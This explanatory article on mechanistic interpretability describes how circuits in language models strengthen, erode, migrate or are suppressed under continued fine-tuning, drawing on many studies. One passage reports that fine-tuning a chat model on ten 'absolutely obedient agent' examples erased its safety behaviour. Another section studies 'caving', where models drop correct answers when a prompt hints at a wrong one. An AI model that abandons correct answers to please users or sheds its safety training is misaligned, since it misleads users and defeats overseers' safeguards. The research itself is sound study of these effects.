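# Detecting when learned mechanisms weaken or disappear during continued training

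## What a learned mechanism is, and what it means to lose one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on example data. In the process, the weights come to encode internal computations that produce particular behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject or repeating a name from earlier in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, call such a computation a mechanism.

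Training rarely stops once a mechanism has formed. A language model first completes its pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. It then usually goes through fine-tuning on narrower data and often through reinforcement learning, and its developer may update it again after release. All of this continued training changes weights that existing mechanisms depend on, and ordinary training has no step that checks whether those mechanisms still work. However, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, which makes it possible to find out afterwards what happened to a mechanism.

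### The induction circuit

One simple mechanism will serve as an example throughout. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score called a logit.

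Suppose a text mentions Tobias Wren, and the name Tobias comes up again some sentences later. The induction circuit makes "Wren" a likely next token in two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer, called the previous-token head, copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "Wren" carries the information "preceded by Tobias". Then, at the second "Tobias", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, matches the current token against those records, attends to "Wren" and raises its logit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer could not do this because "Wren" and the second "Tobias" share no information before the first head has acted.

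The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next and its output raises that token's logit. Because this definition depends on what the head does, a head can stop qualifying without any change to its own weights if the previous-token head no longer supplies the records.

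Olsson and colleagues also proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its input without any change to its weights. They rated their evidence as strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large models.

### Tools for finding a mechanism

The two heads form a circuit, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on some task. Its nodes are units such as heads or neurons, and its edges represent causal influence between them.

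A mechanism can also be described by the information it handles. At each position, a layer produces a vector, which is a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers usually assume that a recognisable property of the input, such as "the previous token was Tobias", corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, called a feature. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write a layer's activation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, in which case the directions overlap and single neurons respond to several properties.

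A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each by whether the property holds, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier works on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that probing identifies correlations and that causal claims need an intervention.

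The bluntest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the behaviour gets. Zero is an arbitrary value and can push later layers into states that never occur in normal operation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard averages, or values taken from other inputs, as more principled, because they remove what varies between inputs and keep what is constant. Removing almost anything may do some damage, so a control is also important. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the control for ablating induction heads is to ablate an equal number of other heads chosen at random.

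Activation patching is more selective. In the procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a similar prompt, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the output moves towards the first prompt's answer. They repeat this for other components. Copying from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

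Patching can detect a head with one pair of prompts and miss it with another, even when the head matters equally in both cases. Suppose the intact prompt is "Tobias Wren … Tobias". If the corrupted prompt has "Finch" in place of "Wren", the previous-token head carries the same record in both runs ("preceded by Tobias"), so patching that head changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt instead has "Amelia" in place of the first "Tobias", the records differ, and copying the intact record into the corrupted run makes the model predict "Wren" again.

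Once someone has proposed a circuit, faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces alone. Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit C and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the gap in logits between the right and the wrong answer, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. If the gap is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75. They pair this with completeness, which is the same fraction when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model runs as usual. It should be close to 0, and a high value means that other components can do the job too.

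None of these tests is enough by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls evidence for a circuit strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

### Forgetting as a drop in performance

Researchers studied what networks lose long before they looked for circuits in language models. Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network and school arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network first learned 17 sums involving the number one perfectly, then trained on sums involving two. Within five learning trials on the new sums,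 its score on the old ones had fallen from 100 to 20 percent, and by 15 trials it got none of them right. In this study, forgetting meant giving wrong answers to sums the network had previously answered correctly.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, objected that the weights might still encode something about the old sums despite the network's poor answers. If the sums were completely gone, relearning them should take as long as learning new problems of equal difficulty, but their network relearned the old sums faster. French adds that later work found cases of more thorough forgetting, and that most discussions had come to use both performance and relearning speed as measures. Masip and colleagues (2026) still find that researchers often measure forgetting by performance, or by overall comparisons of a network's last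 layer, and overlook the underlying mechanisms.

Developmental interpretability follows mechanisms through training. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) named the field and described it as the study of "how structure incrementally emerges through phase transitions during training". A phase transition here is an abrupt reorganisation, and the formation of induction heads was one of their two main examples. They emphasised formation because they wanted to understand a finished network by retracing its development, much as developmental biologists do with organisms, and hoped to catch dangerous capabilities early enough to prevent them or abort the training. Abrupt changes are also easy to spot. Losses fit this programme less well because a mechanism may fade over a long stretch of training without an abrupt change. Hoogland and colleagues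 recognised a similar problem for formation, listing the possibility that networks acquire most structure gradually as one way the agenda could fail.

### Ways to lose a mechanism

The term "dissolution" covers cases in which a mechanism stops, or seems to stop, performing its former function. These cases differ in what happens to the behaviour, to the information a probe can read, and to causal dependence, meaning how much ablating the original components degrades the behaviour.

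In *suppression*, the behaviour stops while the information behind it remains. The model no longer continues "Tobias" with "Wren", yet a probe at the position of "Wren" still recovers the preceding token. Ablating the circuit may now change little, because the output no longer depends on it. The model can still use the information elsewhere. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using a rule when generating text from interpreting the same rule when reading, and a model can stop using a rule while still being able to interpret it.

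*Erosion* is the gradual and lasting loss of the information itself. Probes fall towards chance, the old components have nothing left to contribute, and relearning loses its head start. Masip and colleagues describe the geometry of such a loss through a feature's allocated capacity, which sets how cleanly a linear readout can recover the feature:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

Here φ_i is the feature's vector, and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 each have a capacity of 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5 because its neighbour's interference is now larger relative to its own signal. Capacity can fall through fading (the vector shrinks) or overlap (it turns towards others), and later layers cannot recover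 what either destroys. Masip and colleagues contrast this with readout misalignment, where the feature keeps its capacity but later layers still read its old direction or strength. Realigning the readout can in principle repair that damage, so misalignment is one way suppression can happen.

A mechanism *weakens* when the same components perform the same computation with less effect. For example, the induction head still attends to "Wren" but raises its logit by two instead of four. A probe can still read the information, and ablating the mechanism hurts performance less than it did before. The behaviour may get worse or may not visibly change. Weakening can be an early stage of erosion, but it can also stop partway.

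In *repurposing*, a mechanism's components stay active but serve a different computation. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which in-context learning fades although the later heads of an induction circuit remain and keep copying. The earlier heads have stopped attending to the previous token and no longer write the information they used to, so the later heads now copy as part of another strategy. Ablating the later heads still hurts the model, but on a different task, so someone who looked only at total damage would wrongly conclude that the old circuit was intact.

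*Migration* is the reverse case, where the function stays but the components that carry it change. Neuroscientists observe a similar process, representational drift, in which different neurons come to carry a representation over days and weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) applies the term to language models. During migration, the model's behaviour holds steady and a probe refitted at each checkpoint keeps working, though an old probe may fail because the representation has moved. Ablating the original components has little effect on the behaviour, while ablating the current ones impairs it substantially. Turnover, the share of a mechanism's components at one checkpoint that are no longer part of it at a later one, measures how far the migration has gone.

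### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose accuracy on repeated names falls from 95 to 40 percent. Suppression, erosion, repurposing or severe weakening could each cause that drop. The remedy depends on the cause. A little retraining may restore a suppressed ability, but the model has to relearn an eroded one.

Steady accuracy doesn't show whether a circuit is intact, has migrated, or has weakened. It can hide weakening because accuracy depends only on which token ranks first. If "Wren" led the next candidate by six logits and now leads by two, every answer is still correct. Loss and logit differences do reflect the smaller margin, but they also measure only the output, not which mechanism produced it.

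Redundancy can also hide the loss of a mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup heads, components that normally contribute little to a task but contribute more when the main ones fail. In the case they cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A model could lose its main induction heads during continued training and still repeat names almost as well as before, but with less redundancy left. Backups also distort the internal tests, because a head looks less important under ablation when another immediately takes over.

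A probe can still succeed after a mechanism's suppression, migration or weakening. Ablating the original components may do little harm after suppression, erosion or migration. Neither test alone can distinguish these outcomes, so telling them apart takes several measurements on the same checkpoints.

### Gone by which test, on which task, since when

Even a careful finding that a circuit has vanished depends on the method used to detect it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives each head an induction score and counts heads that score above 0.3 as induction heads. The score is the head's average attention from a token in a repeated sequence to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head whose score falls from 0.31 to 0.29 is no longer counted, even though it has barely changed.

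Faithfulness has a similar problem. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the same circuit shift with seemingly minor choices, such as whether the researcher ablates whole components or single connections between them. Scores also depend on the formula. In their main case study, they report the circuit's logit gap as a percentage of the full model's, without subtracting a baseline. By that formula, the example circuit above would score 80 percent instead of 0.75. Someone who changed formulas between checkpoints could report a loss or a gain when the circuit had not changed. A reported loss may also apply only to the layer under study. When Masip and colleagues say that a feature vanishes, they mean that one layer no longer encodes it.

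The task used to test for a mechanism matters because similar behaviours can rely on separate circuits. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words as units of meaning. The two kinds work in parallel, and a model without the token-copying heads paraphrases text it would otherwise copy verbatim. A test with nonsense strings would reveal that loss, but a word-translation test could miss it.

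Comparing two checkpoints can also give a misleading picture of change. Some of the apparent change is measurement noise, and the only way to know how much is to measure the same checkpoint twice. Wilam does this with two sets of prompts drawn from one design. When each set is used to select the 5 percent of neurons that respond most to a piece of Python grammar, about 16 percent of the selected neurons differ within a single trained checkpoint, so turnover between checkpoints is evidence of change only above that level. If the first checkpoint comes before the circuit reached full strength, a later decline may look like no change. Two checkpoints also show only the net difference, so a component that left the circuit and returned between them appears to have stayed throughout.

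## Fine-tuning that strengthens or corrupts existing circuits

Most researchers who have followed a known circuit through fine-tuning report that it survived and grew stronger. This evidence comes mainly from circuits whose output the new training rewarded, so it does not show that fine-tuning generally poses little risk to what a model learned in pretraining. When the data reward a different output, the same circuits can reverse within a few epochs (full passes through the training data).

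### Wrappers and bypasses

Early evidence that fine-tuning leaves older mechanisms in place came from models that had stopped showing the older behaviour. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In many of the fine-tuning strings, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get the answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of a capability that the model still uses.

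Wrappers appeared in models whose pretraining had included little counting of *b*. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and made the models worse at counting *b*. Linear probes could still read the number of *a*s from the intermediate layers. The fine-tuned models also had a modest head start in a relearning test. They counted *a* perfectly again after about 3,000 training steps, while a control model pretrained to count *b* rather than *a* needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger weight updates).

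The same test gave a clearer result on models that write short children's stories. One fine-tuning method cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12 percent, the same as the starting rate of a control model pretrained on data without twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, 56 percent of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31 percent of the control's. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so measuring relearning only at the end point would have missed the difference.

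Fine-tuning is more likely to add only a wrapper around an old computation when the learning rate is low. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer compiled from a hand-written program, whose attention is easy to interpret. At a low learning rate, its heads kept attending to the letter from the original task. At a higher rate, they stopped only when the training strings had no fixed relation between that letter and the new one. An old computation tends to stay if it helps with the new task, but large enough updates can remove it if it doesn't.

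A behaviour can also stop without a localised wrapper. A transformer's MLP layers, which sit between its attention steps, process each position's activations separately. Each neuron in these layers adds a fixed vector to the activations when it fires, and some neurons' vectors raise the logits of insults. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located such neurons in GPT-2 medium. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The toxicity score of the model's replies to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

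DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO. Small shifts across many neurons in earlier layers had moved the activations to a region where the toxic neurons fired less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. They conjecture that the bypass is spread across many neurons because DPO penalises drift from the original model, which discourages large local changes.

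*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that the bypass explains less of the drop in toxicity than it first seemed to. The paper set the toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activation levels and left the other neurons free to respond. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the drop, depending on the model. Switching a mechanism back on can therefore restore a behaviour even if switching it off was not the main reason the behaviour stopped.

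### Patching between models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied an ability that improves with fine-tuning. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and end with a query such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66 percent of the time, where chance is 14 percent. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic reach 82 percent. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while FLoat-7B was fine-tuned by updating all the weights.

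The researchers found the circuit in Llama-7B using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another. The circuit has 72 attention heads in four groups. Structure readers gather information from the statement about the queried box. Position detectors use it to determine the correct object's position in the list, and position transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt. Value fetchers then attend to the object at that position and raise its logit.

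If these heads carry a position, copying their activations from a prompt that asks about the third box should make the model name the third object in its own list, whatever that object is. The model usually did so, both before and after fine-tuning.

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit alone |
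|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. Llama's circuit therefore still works in the arithmetic models, and works better there than in Llama, but it scores 9 or 10 points lower than the full arithmetic models.

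To find where the improvement arises, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, while this version uses one prompt and two models:

1. Run Goat on a box prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, and overwrite the outputs of the corresponding heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of Llama finish the computation with its own weights, and record its answer.
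4. Repeat this over many prompts and for each group of heads, and compare the resulting accuracy with the 66 percent of Llama and the 82 percent of Goat.

Patching the value fetchers alone brought Llama up to Goat's level, and patching the position transmitters also gave a substantial gain. Either patch could have failed if fine-tuning had changed how these heads encode information so much that Llama's later layers could not use it.

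The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their saved outputs already include every improvement made earlier in Goat. Restoring full accuracy through these heads therefore shows that the improvement passes through them, but not that it all arises in them. The gain from the transmitters suggests that some of it arises earlier.

The same procedure could help diagnose why a behaviour disappeared, by patching activations from an earlier checkpoint into a later one. If the behaviour returns, the later layers can still use the signal, and the fault is in the patched heads or before them. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have broken or may require a different encoding.

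When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit afresh in Goat, they found 175 heads, which they describe as roughly a superset of Llama's 72. The new circuit included 27 of Llama's 40 value fetchers, 6 of its 7 position transmitters, 16 of its 20 position detectors and all 5 structure readers. In total, 54 of the 72 heads reappeared and a quarter did not, even though the study is known for showing that circuits persist. It is unclear how much of this difference is noise without comparing two independent searches in the same model.

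Fine-tuning probably did not add all the extra heads, either. Path patching ranks heads but sets no cutoff, so the researchers chose to start with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for Goat, then pruned the least useful ones. The Goat circuit also scores 77 percent when run inside the original Llama, higher than Llama's own circuit or the full Llama model. Many of the extra heads could apparently help with the task before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that averaging out the heads outside the circuit also removes some that work against the right answer.

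### Amplification on the task itself

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on indirect object identification, a task for which earlier work had mapped the model's circuit. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that occurs only once. In the circuit, name-mover heads copy "Rebecca" to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, "Mark". Negative name movers work against the task by lowering the logit of "Rebecca". Backup name movers take over when the main ones fail.

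The average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.55 in the original model. It rose to 6.32 after one epoch, 11.56 after three and 26.83 after a hundred. Chhabra and colleagues call this circuit amplification and trace it to several changes:

- Existing heads did their old jobs more strongly. One name mover, for instance, paid less attention to the repeated name than before.
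- New heads joined the circuit and copied the work of older ones.
- Some backup heads became regular name movers. One of them contributed 0.4 logits before fine-tuning and 1.8 after three epochs.

The original heads accounted for most of the fine-tuned circuit's logit difference. After three epochs, the newly found circuit produced a logit difference of 11.50, and the original heads, run alone in the same fine-tuned model, came within 2.2 of it. After a hundred epochs, the gap was only 0.41 out of 26.65. The circuit had grown from 1.92 to 2.68 percent of the model by then, but the added heads contributed very little.

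The negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit, also grew stronger and stayed strong through a hundred epochs. As a possible explanation, Chhabra and colleagues point to other work that links these heads to self-repair, the way a model compensates when one of its components fails. Growth in such heads is not by itself a sign that a circuit is breaking down, since here the heads that raise the right answer's logit grew too and the overall margin kept rising.

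Chhabra and colleagues also used a narrower kind of cross-model patching, copying only a head's attention pattern (how strongly it attends to each position) from the fine-tuned model into the original. The original weights still determined what the head wrote to later layers. Copying the pattern alone improved performance, so part of the amplification comes from changes in how strongly the heads attend to each position.

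A logit difference of 3.55 already means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the original GPT-2 gets around 98 percent of these sentences right. Accuracy therefore had little room to improve, and most of the growth in logit difference widened the model's margin. Chhabra and colleagues also averaged over sentences from the fine-tuning dataset, which has 6,360 examples built from fifteen templates, so some of the later growth may reflect familiarity with those templates.

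### Training on wrong answers

The same circuit changed very differently when the model was fine-tuned on data with other names as the answer. In one corrupted dataset, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the final name with a random one that did not occur in the sentence, such as "Stephanie". After three epochs, the model still ranked "Mary" first on a prompt where "Mary" was the right answer, but its logit of 21.70 was only slightly above those of "Elizabeth" (21.40) and "Melissa" (21.34).

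The model still slightly favored the right name on that prompt, so an accuracy test would not have detected a problem. But the name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the S-inhibition heads were steering them away from both names in the sentence. With longer training, that slight preference also disappeared.

In a second dataset, the repeated name became the answer, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name mover heads now copied "Mark", and the negative name mover heads still opposed them, lowering the logit of "Mark" instead of "Rebecca".

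This is repurposing, whereas the S-inhibition heads lost almost all their influence, and ablating them hardly changed the result. Ablation can't show whether these heads still detected the repeated name (suppression) or no longer did (erosion).

A third dataset broke the repetition by giving the second clause an unrelated subject, as in "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca", but the researchers found no noticeable change in the circuit. This is possibly because the right answer was still a name from earlier in the sentence, so training still rewarded copying it.

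Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on clean data, using three epochs for the model corrupted with random names and five for the one corrupted with repeated names. Performance recovered, and the name movers again copied the right name, more strongly than in the original GPT-2. The recovered circuits reproduced 95 and 96 percent of their models' performance. They contained some new heads but worked in the same way as the original circuit.

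The researchers call this neuroplasticity and attribute it to the inertia of pretrained models. It is good evidence that a few epochs of bad data need not do permanent damage, but weaker evidence that the old circuit survived, because the experiment had no control model that learned the task without ever having had the circuit. Jain and colleagues included such a control, and it had nearly caught up by the end of their tests.

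In a second task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and favours endings above 32. Chhabra and colleagues trained it on examples in which the second year was earlier than the first. At the three-epoch checkpoint, the probability it gave to later years minus the probability it gave to earlier ones had fallen to −97 percent. The MLP layers now favoured earlier years, and most of the attention heads were no longer part of the circuit.

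After three epochs of retraining on clean data, the score reached 94 percent and the heads were back in the circuit. Head 1 in layer 9, for example, was in the circuit after clean fine-tuning, dropped out after corruption and returned after retraining.

### Tasks the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that amplification reflects the choice of tasks. A model that already does a task well has a suitable circuit, so there is little need for fine-tuning to build another. They therefore chose mathematical tasks on which their main model, Pythia-1.4B, did badly. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 15.7 to 91.5 percent on continuing number sequences, from 18.8 to 91.4 percent on least common multiples, and from 39.75 to 95.75 percent on multiplication and division.

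At each checkpoint, they scored the connections between components by their estimated effect on the output and kept the top 5 percent as the circuit. They measured change as

Δ_S = (1/n) Σ_t (Δs_{t→t+1} / S_0) × 100%

where Δs is the number of nodes, or of edges, that joined or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, S_0 is the number in the initial circuit, and n is the number of intervals. If a circuit starts with 200 edges and 40 of them change in an average interval, the rate is 20 percent.

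Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most components stayed, but the connections between them changed a great deal, mainly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning formed new circuits. The changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off, and the pattern held with LoRA, with full fine-tuning and in two larger models.

Edges change more than nodes partly because of the method. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so if noise pushes edges back and forth across the 5 percent cutoff, edges will tend to change more than nodes even when the computation is the same. The researchers checked that their circuits were more stable under altered input data than those of a randomly initialised model, but there is no baseline for how many edges differ when the search runs twice on one checkpoint with equivalent data.

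The circuit found before fine-tuning may also not perform the task correctly. A model that gets 16 percent of number sequences right is mostly producing wrong answers, and a circuit can faithfully reproduce those answers. Large changes to that circuit may show that the model replaced a poor method with a good one, rather than that it lost a mechanism that worked.

These findings conflict less with the amplification studies than they seem to. Prakash and colleagues tested whether a set of heads still performed the task, but left the connections among those heads intact, so they could have missed changes in the connections between heads that kept their roles. The criticism also fits the box task poorly, since Llama's 66 percent left plenty of room for improvement, and applies much better to GPT-2's 98 percent on indirect objects.

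A more direct test would hold the method fixed and vary how well the model performs before fine-tuning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by tracking circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Circuits changed less on tasks the models had already mastered, as the selection argument predicts, but they still changed considerably. On one task that began above 85 percent accuracy, other components replaced many of the most important ones. The paper also reports substantial change even when accuracy started at 100 percent.

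Their main measure adds up how much the causal effect of each connection changes, so a circuit that only grew stronger could also register as having moved. The replaced components are therefore better evidence that a circuit moved. In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), circuits located from the weights before fine-tuning shared only 18 to 26 of their 50 most influential nodes with the circuit of the fully fine-tuned model, which solved its tasks perfectly. High accuracy at the start makes a circuit more likely to stay the same, but does not guarantee it.

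### Circuits that the training does not target

A developer worried about side effects needs to know what happens to circuits that the new training data do not exercise. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies a circuit behind an unwanted behavior. Language models often abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at a wrong option, for example with "I think the answer is B". The paper calls this caving, and a common explanation is that training on human preferences teaches it.

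A few attention heads accounted for much of the hints' effect on the models' answers. In three models and across four kinds of hint, resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of the answers that the hint had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether later training had built caving into these heads. In the final model, they replaced the weights that determine what these heads attend to and how they write their output with the corresponding weights from the pretrained model. Caving hardly changed, so those weights do not explain the difference between the two models. Copying whole early layers from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one did increase caving, which shows that the method can detect an effect.

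Later training changed when the circuit took effect. Most of the pretrained models followed hints in plain text, but four of the six could barely answer questions in a chat format, which left few correct answers for a hint to overturn. Comparing models in chat format therefore made later training appear to create caving. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it. A circuit could likewise look lost if a later model merely handles the test format badly.

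Fine-tuning on about 200 generic assistant replies, none containing hints, raised caving in chat format to the level of a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the same eight heads undid 54 to 73 percent of these new errors. Ordinary assistant training had brought an existing circuit into use.

The final reinforcement learning stage then made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two model families, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the models from before and after this stage, in six middle layers just below the heads that attend most to the hinted option. The swap moved each model's sensitivity to hints 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other's. A circuit's influence can thus change because the layers that feed into it change.

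In one model family, the first controls for that localisation failed a criterion the researchers had set in advance, because some random sets of layers had as much effect as the chosen six. Those sets included the layer with the most important output head. New random sets that excluded this layer moved the models less than 30 percent of the way. Outside multiple-choice questions, the circuit contributed only modestly.

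The amplification studies include two smaller checks on circuits that the fine-tuning did not target. Goat and FLoat improved at box tracking after fine-tuning on arithmetic alone. Chhabra and colleagues measured the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 models fine-tuned on general data. The logit difference was 3.55 in the original model, 5.39 after fine-tuning on instruction data, 4.5 after mathematical text and 3.46 after Wikipedia text. They present these results as amplification carrying over to general fine-tuning, but the Wikipedia result is slightly below the original value.

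These studies also have a selection problem, separate from the one Wang and colleagues raised. Prakash and colleagues chose box tracking because fine-tuned models had become better at it. Gupta and colleagues started with a behaviour that finished models show and looked for its origins in the pretrained models. Working backwards like this can only find circuits that survived training, because an erased circuit leaves no behaviour to trace.

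A fairer test would be to pick a range of circuits in the pretrained model, fine-tune the model on data that use none of them, and track every circuit, including those for tasks on which the model gets worse. The check on general data comes closest to this, but it covers only one circuit, measured once in each model.

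## Knowledge that is hidden and can return

Researchers can closely track declining factual recall by teaching a model invented facts. They then know what the model learned before fine-tuning and can keep those facts out of the new data. These experiments have produced some of the clearest cases of suppression.

### Lost answers about invented people

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A language model then went through three stages of training:

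1. It read biographies of 100,000 people.
2. It learned to answer questions about people from this group, such as "What is the birth city of Curtis Chase Emley?" This stage, called Task 0, taught it a format for answering but no new facts.
3. In Task 1, it trained on questions and answers about 20,000 people it had never seen.

Within the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 steps, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

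To find out whether the facts were still in the weights, the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from every stage on half of the Task 0 data for one epoch, then tested them on the other half. This is a stricter version of the relearning test because the retraining data leave out the answers being tested. One person's birth city can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could restore the format but not supply the missing facts. The model gave 11 percent of the old answers correctly at the end of Task 1 and 96 percent after the retraining.

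Zheng and colleagues called this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on both underlying knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task, and that the model had lost only the alignment. The first 150 steps of training on Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same space as training on Task 0 had, which suggests that they undid the effects of the earlier training. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) explains spurious forgetting more narrowly, as a disruption in the first few tokens of the model's output.

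The later steps of Task 1 changed the lower layers in a very different space, so the researchers tried freezing those layers. This raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11 to 44 percent, and the model still learned more than 99 percent of the new answers. Mixing in 20 percent of the old data raised Task 0 accuracy to 77 percent. Freezing therefore prevents only part of the suppression, and freezing more layers slowed learning of the new task.

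The same paper describes a similar reversal in safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100 percent to 0, and training it on ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought the score back to about 99 percent. This is weaker evidence than the biography result that the original training survived, because ten refusals might teach a model a general habit of refusing, whereas training on half of the biographies cannot teach it the facts in the other half.

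Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign that the abilities can survive in the weights, since a prompt doesn't change them. Palit and colleagues asked what hides the knowledge, and whether training on new data alone could reveal it again.

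### Forgetting that reverses without replay

The researchers pretrained small transformers on two populations, A and B, each made up of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for people in A and the other for people in B, so if someone in A came from Boston, nobody in B did. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people, without any further training on A or B.

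When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. In a transformer with MLP layers, it was still 94 percent after 1,000 steps. When the new answers came only from B's half, recall of A fell to 53 percent by step 30, recovered to 93 percent as the model learned the new facts, and later declined to 75 percent. Recall of B barely changed during the initial drop.

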